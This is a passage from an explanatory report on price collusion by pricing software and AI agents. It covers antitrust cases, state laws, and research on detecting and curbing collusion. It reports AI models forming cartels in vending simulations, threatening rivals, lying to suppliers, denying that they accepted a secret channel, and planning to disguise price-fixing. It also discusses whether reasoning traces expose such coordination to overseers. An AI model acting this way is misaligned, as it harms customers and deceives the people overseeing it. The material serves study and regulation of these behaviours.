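The neutral description still made clear that the tool was private and exclusive, but did not mention unfairness. The two models that had refused the tool now often accepted it, and four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Some of the newer models denied having accepted a tool when only their public report was visible. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair.

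Agents can accept a private channel without colluding, and some games allow players to confer in private. Whether they collude depends on how they use the channel. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this only with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have used the channel to collude. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel promised not to challenge each other in 74 per cent of their messages and revealed their hands in 80 per cent. Their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. The hints also reduced challenges, but they explicitly told partners not to challenge each other, so those agents were following instructions.

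### Cartels between vending machines

The company Andon Labs has language models run simulated businesses for much longer. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and is prompted to do whatever it takes to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Most customers choose the cheapest machine, so the models have good reason to prevent price wars.

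Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one agreement in detail. Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether rivals might report it for colluding, and concluded that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices. It then agreed to a proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. Later it noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with price wars if they did not keep to the agreed price.

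In June 2026, Andon Labs ran five Arena games with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were attempts to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

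In its reasoning during one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

The next model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. These agreements often broke down. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi one. According to Inc. Russia's account of Andon Labs' results, GPT-5.6 Sol once persuaded its rivals not to charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management, which never intervened in any dispute, to fine or disqualify Opus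 5.

Matching a price cut hardly punishes the seller who made it. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day. At $2.15, each seller earns $6.50 a day. A seller that alone charges $2.14 takes every customer and earns $19.20. Once the others match that price, each earns $6.40. Cheating therefore brings in an extra $12.70 on the first day and costs 10 cents on each later day, so the others would have to match the price for 127 days to cancel the gain. The lysine producers solved this problem with compensation, but a vending-machine agent could only threaten a price war, which would work only if its rivals believed the threat.

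In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three newer models in four Arena games, and none of them colluded (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model could do well without a cartel. But all three models still lied to their suppliers, so they had not become honest in general.

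### Prompt, game or disposition

The prompt alone did not cause the collusion, because different models given the same task in the vending-machine games behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel that Fable 5 proposed, and Opus 5.5 refused to collude, although Opus 5 had done so in every game. The two Opus models faced different opponents, which could matter because a cartel needs willing partners, but Opus 5.5 rejected the idea in its own reasoning. Training must have given these models different tendencies.

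In two of the models, those tendencies depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's to 24 per cent. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the other ten models answered much as before. The prompt retained the rules and the scoring system, so the agents could easily infer their goal. A model's disposition to collude is therefore better described by its responses to many different prompts than by a single rate.

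The agents may also have thought they were playing a game in which collusion was allowed. Lying is part of Liar's Bar, and an offer from the game's designer may look like a legitimate move. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by no longer saying that the offer came from the designer. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the private channel fell to 52 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero. But both models still accepted the hints every time, and the other models that had accepted the standard offer hardly changed.

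This explanation fits Opus 4.8 best. The model colluded after deciding that the simulation allowed collusion, and another time declined because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. The explanation fits Fable 5 less well, because that model had said price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation.

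According to Inc. Russia, the researchers accept that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the games are a weak basis for ranking models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that current models can tell a game from real life, as people usually can. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that mistook a real shop for a simulation and reasoned the same way would cheat real people.

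## RealPage, the casino hotels and the law on shared pricing software

Many of the language-model sellers fixed prices by messaging one another. Competing firms may not need to do so if they all give private data to the same software company and follow its pricing advice. American courts are now working out when this counts as an agreement, mostly in cases about flats and hotel rooms.

### Setting rents with rivals' data

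RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords who own or manage blocks of flats. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords had agreed to share confidential data through the software and to align their rents. They put RealPage's share of the American market for such software at about 80 per cent. (That is a share of the software market, not of rented homes.)

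RealPage's products AIRM and YieldStar take data directly from landlords' record-keeping software. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. RealPage trained its models of supply and demand on such data, and its software used competing landlords' data again whenever it recommended a rent.

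Landlords can look up one another's advertised rents, but an advertisement doesn't show that a tenant has negotiated a free month or that many flats will soon be empty. The lysine producers had to telephone their sales figures to a manager at Ajinomoto every month, whereas RealPage's software collected the equivalent figures automatically. Its recommendations let a landlord benefit from rivals' data without having to see it. The complaint quotes one landlord who said he had always liked the product for this reason and added, "That's classic price fixing".

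The software also had built-in rules that tended to push rents up. Suppose, in a simplified version, that rents at competing buildings set a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200. The software never went below the floor, so if the model calculated that a landlord should charge $1,700, it would recommend $1,800. But it was allowed to exceed the ceiling, so if the model calculated $2,300, it could recommend $2,300. If both cases are equally common, the average recommendation is $2,050, compared with an average of $2,000 for the rents the model calculated.

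Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that declining took more time than accepting. RealPage also urged clients to approve recommendations automatically, and its pricing advisers acted as a "check and balance" on property managers. RealPage has said publicly that clients accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases, but the software can affect rents even when landlords reject its recommendations. A landlord who would have charged $2,000, receives a recommendation of $2,150 and settles on $2,100 has rejected the advice and still raised the rent by $100.

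According to Holland & Knight (2025), the amended complaint also accuses landlords of discussing rents and occupancy directly and of regularly telephoning one another in "call arounds". In one example from the complaint, reported by Multifamily Dive, Greystar, a large landlord, told its competitor Willow Bridge the settings at which it automatically accepted the software's recommendations. A competitor with that information knows how closely Greystar will follow the software. If the allegations are true, the landlords had ordinary illicit contacts as well as shared software, so the case is a poor test of whether software alone can amount to an agreement.

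### Did rents rise?

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used data from 2005 to 2019 to compare American buildings whose managers used pricing software with others in the same markets. Managers with the software raised rents more when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak. Software that only predicted demand better would have the same effect, so this finding is not evidence of collusion.

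They therefore tested whether rents looked as if each landlord was maximising its own profit or as if users of the software were maximising their combined profit. Suppose a landlord with 100 let flats raises the rent by $50 a month and loses four tenants, each worth $1,500 a month in profit. It gains $4,800 from the tenants who stay but loses $6,000, so a landlord pricing alone would not raise the rent. But if two of the four move to buildings that use the same software, those buildings gain $3,000. The group is then $1,800 better off, so landlords pricing jointly would make the increase.

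Calder-Wang and Kim found that joint pricing fitted the data better than independent pricing, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat. These results depend on their model of how readily tenants move between buildings. If the model overstates how readily they move, independently set rents will look too high and therefore coordinated.

RealPage denies wrongdoing. It argues that landlords make their own decisions, that the software recommends cuts as well as increases, and that rents are high because there are too few homes. Calder-Wang and Kim's results support the claim about cuts. The claim about a housing shortage may well be true, but even if the shortage explains most of a $2,000 rent, coordination can still explain another $25.

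### What the settlements forbid

RealPage agreed to settle with the government in November 2025. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats, did the same in July 2026. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the terms of the Willow Bridge settlement.

| | RealPage | Willow Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals' private data in live recommendations | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned, in its own software and any it licenses |
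| Rivals' private data in training | Only if at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Banned |
| Floors and ceilings | Symmetrical, with limits that each landlord chooses | No floors based on competitors' rents |
| Meetings of RealPage's users | No talk of pricing strategies or private data | Must stay away |
| Outside monitor | Three years, which the government can extend by 18 months | Only if it uses uncertified outside software or breaks the terms |

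Under the symmetry rule, software that can go 5 per cent above a ceiling of $2,200 must also be able to go 5 per cent below a floor of $1,800, to $1,710. Willow Bridge may not combine data from the owners it works for, because those owners compete and could otherwise coordinate through their shared manager. It also may not agree with a competing manager to use the same product.

The age limit on RealPage's training data should make the software less useful for catching undercutters. For example, ten landlords with identical flats can collude if their discount factor over the time they take to notice an undercut is at least 0.9. If their annual discount factor is 0.8, the figure is 0.98 when they notice within a month, so collusion holds, but 0.8 when they notice only after a year, so it fails. However, landlords can still read one another's advertisements, and the settlement lets RealPage's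 software use any publicly available data.

These are settlements, so no court has decided whether the government's account is right. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge states that it is not an admission. The government received eight public comments on the RealPage terms and still supported those terms, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). RealPage's obligations last seven years, and the government can end them after four.

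### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Hotel guests have brought two similar cases over software from Cendyn, with opposite results so far. Both depend partly on whether there was a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a supplier or agent, and the spokes are competitors that each have a contract with it. To prove that the arrangement was automatically illegal, the guests must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. Courts judge most other contracts by the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

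In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests claimed that Las Vegas hotels had inflated room rates by using Cendyn's software. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims* (2025) explains that a Nevada federal court dismissed first the claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, then the claim that each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn restrained trade. The guests appealed only on the second claim, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled against them. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic "Collusion" Theories* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring that the agreement plaintiffs challenge cause a restraint of trade, which the guests had not alleged. A hotel that licenses software remains free to compete on price, even if its rivals license the same software.

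The Atlantic City guests kept the theory that the Las Vegas guests had dropped. They allege that by mid-2018, all the casino-hotels were sending their private room rates and occupancy figures to Cendyn's Rainmaker software. They say Rainmaker combined each hotel's data with its competitors' and loaded a recommended rate directly into the hotel's system several times a day. Staff needed special permission to override the rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. The hotels allegedly charged the recommended rate 90 per cent of the time.

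A New Jersey judge dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately allege an agreement among the hotels. She noted that they had adopted the software over a 14-year period, could still set their own prices, and had not clearly pooled their data. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed her decision in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). It held that the alleged collusion was the hotels' continued use of the software after 2017, so when they first installed it mattered little. The court also thought it unfair to make guests explain how secret software works before they can demand documents from its maker.

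The guests needed more than high prices that moved together to support a conspiracy claim. The court gave particular weight to how casinos earn money. Suppose a hotel lets 800 rooms at $150 and could let 850 at $140. Its room revenue would fall from $120,000 to $119,000, so an ordinary hotel would not cut the price. But if the guests in each extra room also lose $100 in the casino, the hotel gains $5,000 from gambling, which more than covers the lost room revenue. The guests allege that Atlantic City's hotels kept to Rainmaker's rates as occupancy fell. In 2022, the hotels let 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. A former Cendyn executive had also advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

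The court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion, which seems too strong. American consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and hotels short of staff after the pandemic had reason to let fewer rooms. One defendant, the Hard Rock, showed no clear trend in prices, and its occupancy mostly rose. But the guests do not have to rule out such explanations at this stage, because a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible. Cendyn and the Las Vegas hotels have consistently denied wrongdoing, PYMNTS reports.

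The Ninth and Third Circuits answered different questions, so their rulings conflict less than Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) suggests when it describes the Third Circuit's ruling as a break from the Ninth's. The Ninth Circuit considered whether separate licences restrain trade, and the Third Circuit considered whether competitors had plausibly agreed with one another. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* notes that the Third Circuit was the first appeal court to address the hub-and-spoke theory directly. The complaints also differed on data, since the Nevada judge had found no plausible claim that the software passed confidential information between hotels. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says only that the new ruling "potentially"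 creates a conflict. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026.

The International Center for Law & Economics warned the Third Circuit that petrol stations using the same spreadsheet formula might be the next to face such claims. The judges replied that the hotels had alledgedly pooled private data and relied on one another to follow the result, which was much more than using identical tools. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under her test, if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

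### State laws

Several states have legislated without waiting for the courts. New York's law, which covers rented homes, took effect on 15 December 2025. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents or other lease terms based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners.

California's law, Assembly Bill 325, has applied to every industry since 1 January 2026. It covers any shared pricing algorithm that uses competitors' data, whether public or private. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust statute, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. A case like the one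 in Las Vegas might get further in a Californian state court than it did in a federal one.

In the summer of 2026, New Jersey enacted the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as regulating algorithmic rent-setting and surveillance pricing. Surveillance pricing means using personal data to decide what to charge an individual customer. It is a separate problem from collusion because it can harm buyers without any cooperation between sellers.

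### Agents that read only public prices

Two hotels might buy pricing agents from different suppliers. Each agent reads the rates on public booking sites and sets its own hotel's rate without contacting the other. If both learn to keep rates high, guests pay as much as they would to a cartel. Pairs of GPT-4 agents kept prices high in this way, and the petrol chains in Perth may have done so with human staff. But the two hotels have not pooled private data or used a common hub, and American law punishes agreements, not parallel prices alone. Even California's law would not apply to them, because they share no algorithm.

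In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain pricing rules, whether or not anyone agreed to them. He argues that courts look for communication partly because they cannot observe a manager's plan to punish undercutters, but they can examine a program. To decide which rules to ban, researchers would let programs learn in simulated markets, look for features that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and then rerun the simulations without those features.

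The two petrol stations from the German example show what such a rule might look like. If one station cuts its margin to 5 cents, the other earns the most that day, €361, by setting its own margin at 4.25 cents. A program that instead drops to 1 cent earns €150. Giving up €211 makes little sense except as a punishment or a mistake.

A ban on punishment would miss much of the high pricing that researchers have since found. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can be high without threats, and in Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude kept prices up although they seldom responded when a rival undercut them. The ban could also accidentally catch programs like those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which cut prices after a rival's price rise as well as after an undercut. A language model has no written pricing rule for a court to read. An authority could test how an agent responds, but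 a few words in the prompt may change the result. Harrington's proposal therefore suits simple programs better than the agents that firms are starting to use.

Other proposals would hold firms liable for what their agents do. In 2017, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, said that companies would be responsible for their automated systems and must build pricing algorithms that cannot collude. Holding firms liable would stop them from blaming their software, but if a manager could lawfully follow a rival's public prices, an agent could still lawfully do the same.

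To go further, the law would have to make firms liable for high prices or for carelessness. Liability for high prices would require a court to work out the competitive price. This is difficult even in a simulation, where the price changes with the number of sellers, and harder in a real market, where costs and demand also shift. A firm could be penalised for charging more because its product is better. Under liability for carelessness, a court would only have to decide whether the firm tested its agent properly before using it. Large retailers could run such tests, but a small shop could not, and its supplier cannot test the agent with instructions and data that the shop adds later. Firms might also train agents to pass the test, much as the Japanese contractors changed their bids after learning how investigators had flagged them.

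A third approach is to restrict what pricing programs may read or how fast they may respond. This avoids arguments about intent, and experiments in which one agent could not see its rival's prices suggest it might help. But Perth's petrol stations could change prices only once a day, and their margins still rose. In the market that Byrne and colleagues studied, cutting off one petrol firm's access to rivals' data weakened competition. A blanket rule would also delay price cuts that help customers.

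### When AI developers agree to wait

Antitrust law also affects AI developers that want to cooperate on safety. Suppose three developers agree to hold back new models for six months while they test them for dangerous capabilities. Customers wait longer and the developers' existing models face less competition, as would happen if the three had restricted output to raise prices. But this agreement is meant to protect outsiders, who would suffer if a dangerous model came out too soon.

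The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports antitrust experts' views on whether such an agreement needs special protection. Some thought existing law is enough because courts can already tell a narrow, genuine safety measure from a disguised cartel. One respondent pointed out that American antitrust law has long disfavoured exemptions, and another that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Others thought developers need an exemption or official guidance before they will cooperate, because an agreement between competitors to slow innovation is legally risky whatever its motive. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name the respondents or give exact numbers, so the report shows the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

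One respondent who preferred guidance doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the legal test is whether a restraint helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public. A six-month pause justified only by safety looks uncomfortably similar to that ban.

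Developers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. But the letter does not stop customers from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Another respondent preferred regulation in advance. If a law required every developer to pass a safety test before release, developers would not need to agree on a delay.

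The terms of the developers' agreement are more informative than their motives, which may not be decisive because an agreement can protect the public and raise profits at the same time. If each developer may release its model as soon as an independent laboratory has passed it, the three still compete to be first with a safe model. If they agree on a common release date, a developer and its customers have to wait for the others even if its model is already safe.

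## Experiments in detecting and preventing collusion between AI agents

Courts look for an agreement between sellers, but pricing agents that only read public prices may never make one. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of collusion in what agents earn, how they reason and what they write to one another. They have also tried to prevent collusion by changing agents' instructions and training, market rules and the penalties for high prices. Almost all of this work uses simulations, and many of the experiments are small.

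### Measuring what a seller gave up

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing pricing algorithms for regret. A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have earned by pricing differently, given the prices its rivals charged. When both brickworks charge 10, each earns 300 a week. If one had charged 8 while the other still charged 10, it would have earned 360, so its regret is 60. When both charge 8, neither could have earned more by changing its price, so each has zero regret.

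The calculation deliberately leaves out retaliation. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war therefore has regret, and so does one that never learned that undercutting is profitable. This means an auditor doesn't have to determine whether Q-learning programs punish undercutting or just haven't learned that it is profitable.

The auditor needs to know the seller's costs. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers who both charge 1.78 earn 0.322 each, and either could earn 10 per cent more by switching to the most profitable lower price on the price list. But if the product cost 1.35 to make instead of 1, 1.78 would be the most profitable reply to a rival's 1.78. So a seller could pass the audit by exaggerating its costs.

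The simplest audit compares a seller's profit with what the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout, and sellers can pass it by moving their prices together. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 100, and the cheaper of two sellers gets the whole sale. The sellers always charge the same price and split the sale, but they change that price over time.

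| Price both charge | Share of periods | Average revenue from always charging 1 less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25% | 24.75 |
| 70 | 10% | 24.15 |
| 50 | 15% | 24.50 |
| 35 | 20% | 23.80 |
| 25 | 30% | 24.00 |

Each seller earns 27 on average, more than it would have earned by charging any single price throughout, so neither has regret. Yet buyers pay 54 on average for something that would sell for almost nothing under competition. A stricter auditor checks each price separately, looking only at the periods in which the seller charged it. When both sellers charged 100, either could have earned 99 instead of 50 by charging 99, so both fail the stricter test.

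Some arrangements pass even the stricter audit. In the example where two firms divided two goods between them, each sold 40 units of its own good at 60, the most profitable price for a firm with no rival in that good. The auditor finds regret only by also counting the 100 each firm could have earned by selling the other good. When one petrol station can change its price faster than another, both margins rise, but the slower station's regret is only about €1.40 a day on a profit of €321. The audit would also flag sellers that price badly without colluding, such as the GPT agents whose prices drifted above the monopoly level in Lee's markets.

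### Truthful reasoning and high prices

Unlike other pricing programs, language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which provides another source of evidence. An overseer might hope that a model that reports its reasoning truthfully will reveal any collusion, or will not collude at all. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how truthful reasoning relates to collusive prices. They put nine models into markets with two sellers, and eight of those models into markets with three. All the sellers in a market used the same model and set prices for 300 rounds.

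Lee and Park compared the reasoning traces with the prices in two ways. In the two-seller markets, they had another model list the causal links that each trace mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the seller's profit, and used statistical tests to check which of these links appeared in the data. They also used keywords to classify each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared this label with whether the agent had priced below, above or close to its rival's previous price.

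| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes (1 = complete) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 = none) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Five other open models | −2.20 to −0.30 | −1.57 to −0.55 (four models) | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

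Lee and Park found no significant relationship across nine models between collusion and how accurately the models stated the causes of their prices, though nine models are too few to rule one out. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices, but still priced above the competitive level. The two Claude models had the smallest gaps between stated and actual intent, and also colluded.

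The two-seller scores for collusion are probably too high. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 with one prompt, but the maximum possible average is 1. Lee and Park give competitive and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316 per seller, whereas the market's stated settings imply 0.223 and 0.338. If they calculated the scores from the lower figures, the correct scores would be about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5. Their profit figures for three sellers are close to correct, and all three models also scored above zero in that market.

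Successful collusion can also make a truthful trace look false. In representative runs with three sellers, Sonnet 4.5 agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds, and their traces mentioned every rival. The tests found only one of the six possible links between the sellers' prices, though no test can detect that one price responds to another if neither moves. The measure of intent has a similar weakness, because it counts a seller that matches its rival's high price as neutral, not cooperative.

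Lee and Park conclude that reading traces cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. Their results show that a truthful trace doesn't prove that pricing is competitive. But they didn't test an overseer who reads the traces for plans to keep prices up, and they accept that a regulator could have recognised coordination in the Claude models' reasoning.

### Coalitions inside a team

When AI agents work as a team, some of them may collude by coordinating at the expense of the shared goal. *Colosseum* audited teams of agents in three simulated tasks: assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies through hospitals. Each task had a known scoring rule, so the researchers could calculate every agent's regret, which is how far it fell short of its best possible result. They defined a coalition's advantage as the average regret of the other agents minus that of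 its members. If members average 1 point of regret and the others average 4, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel, with no hint about how to use it. Across 19 models, the rating of the messages rose by 0.51 on average. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on what the agents gained. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, when about half would be expected to increase by chance. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased in 15.

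The researchers use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then mostly choose harmless actions. Some of the messages may not have been plans to collude. In one example from a private channel, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that it and its partner avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork except that the other agents cannot see the conversation. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more opportunity to talk.

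An agent's role can affect whether collusion succeeds more than its messages do. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, which had fewer ways to affect the outcome. Overseers with limited time should therefore watch agents in such roles most closely.

### Telling agents not to collude

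A firm can try to prevent collusion through the prompt, but experiments with this approach have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that telling pricing agents to avoid collusion had an effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied firms that divide two goods between them and found that a prohibition in the prompt did not work, but outside enforcement did.

The difference may arise because some forms of collusion are easier for agents to recognise. A seller told not to collude on price can see that it should charge less, but a firm that makes only the good it can produce most cheaply may not recognise this as collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz's results fit this explanation, since a mention of ethical concerns led most of the larger models to refuse a secret channel. Accepting such an offer is a single act that is easier to recognise than leaving a high price unchanged, which requires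 no action. A prohibition also leaves collusion as profitable as before, so it conflicts with the instruction to maximise profit, whereas a penalty gives an agent following that instruction a reason not to collude.

Keppo's and Bracale Syrnikov's teams used different markets, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with a penalty in the same market. He repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers and three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from each seller's profit when prices were too high, and the third added another seller that set its prices at random around 1.47. He ran each combination of prompt and remedy seven times. The collusion index here measures prices, not profits.

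| Remedy | Profit prompt: price | Index | Runs above the competitive price | Sales prompt: price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 | 2 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 | 1.45 | −0.04 | 4 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.43 | −0.09 | 2 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 | 1.29 | −0.57 | 0 |

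With the profit prompt, the warning more than halved the index but left prices above the competitive level in six of seven runs. Damages brought prices close to the competitive level. An instruction can lower prices without making them competitive, so Keppo's and Bracale Syrnikov's findings may be compatible. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because Garra used one model and few runs, and his main statistical tests compare the two prompts rather than each remedy against a baseline without one.

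### Training a model to price differently

Developers can also change the model itself. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of artificial examples from economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to balance its payoff against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The researchers then had the models set prices in a market with two sellers.

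When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, every version charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged least. When the prompt stressed competition, the original still charged slightly more than the competitive price, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, and the moral version charged well below it. Training also reduced the prompt's effect on prices, especially for the moral version.

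This is surprising, because Kantian reasoning can favour a cartel. In the usual formula, a moral seller gives some weight to the profit it would earn if its rival copied its choice. The two petrol stations each sell 12 − 2m + r thousand litres a day, where m is the station's own margin in cents and r is its rival's. If the rival copied its margin, a station would sell 12 − m thousand litres. Stations that care only about actual profit settle on 4 cents. Those that give equal weight to actual profit and the profit they would earn if copied settle on 4.8 cents, and those that consider only the latter choose 6 cents, the monopoly margin.

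The moral version of GPT-4o may therefore have learned something broader than the formula, such as concern for customers, but a developer could not safely assume another model would learn the same thing. Firms would also have little reason to choose an agent that charges less than the competitive price, unless a regulator or platform required it.

### Fines that grow with the price

Garra based his damages on a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine alone does not change the price that a cartel eventually charges. Damages do, because they grow with the overcharge. If the two petrol stations collude at 6 cents, each earns €360 a day instead of the competitive €320. An expected fine of €30 a day, whatever the margin, leaves 6 cents as the most profitable choice, and collusion still pays. Suppose instead that they expect to repay a fraction k of everything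 their customers pay above the competitive margin of 4 cents. Each then earns (12 − m)(m − k(m − 4)), which is highest at

**m = (6 − 8k) / (1 − k).**

If they expect to repay a quarter of the overcharge, the best collusive margin falls to 5.33 cents. If they expect to repay half, it falls to 4 cents, and they gain nothing by colluding.

Garra's agents didn't know about the damages and saw only their reduced profits. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. With the profit prompt, the damages took less than 5 per cent of gross profit on average in the last 50 periods. But his regulator knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate.

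Penalties can also work on programs that learn by trial and error. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* reports that Chica and colleagues (2024) changed the learning rule of Q-learning programs to penalise a seller for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and nearly vanished when it was large. Sellers that all charge the same high price would avoid the penalty, since none is above the average, so it probably works by discouraging a seller from raising its price first, as BP did in Perth. To impose such a penalty, a regulator would need access to the learning rule or some way to make the program lose actual profit.

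### Rewarding the seller who undercuts

Online platforms can influence prices by choosing which sellers customers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that show sellers to more customers as a reward for cutting prices.

Suppose the two brickworks sell through a platform that shows only the cheaper one. An undercutter now sells all 100 loads instead of 90 and earns 400 in the first week. The threshold discount factor rises from 0.375 to (400 − 300) / (400 − 200), or 0.50. The platform could also keep sending every customer to whichever brickworks cut its price first, even after the other matches it. The undercutter would then earn 400 every week instead of 300, and the brickworks could not sustain the price of 10, however patient they were.

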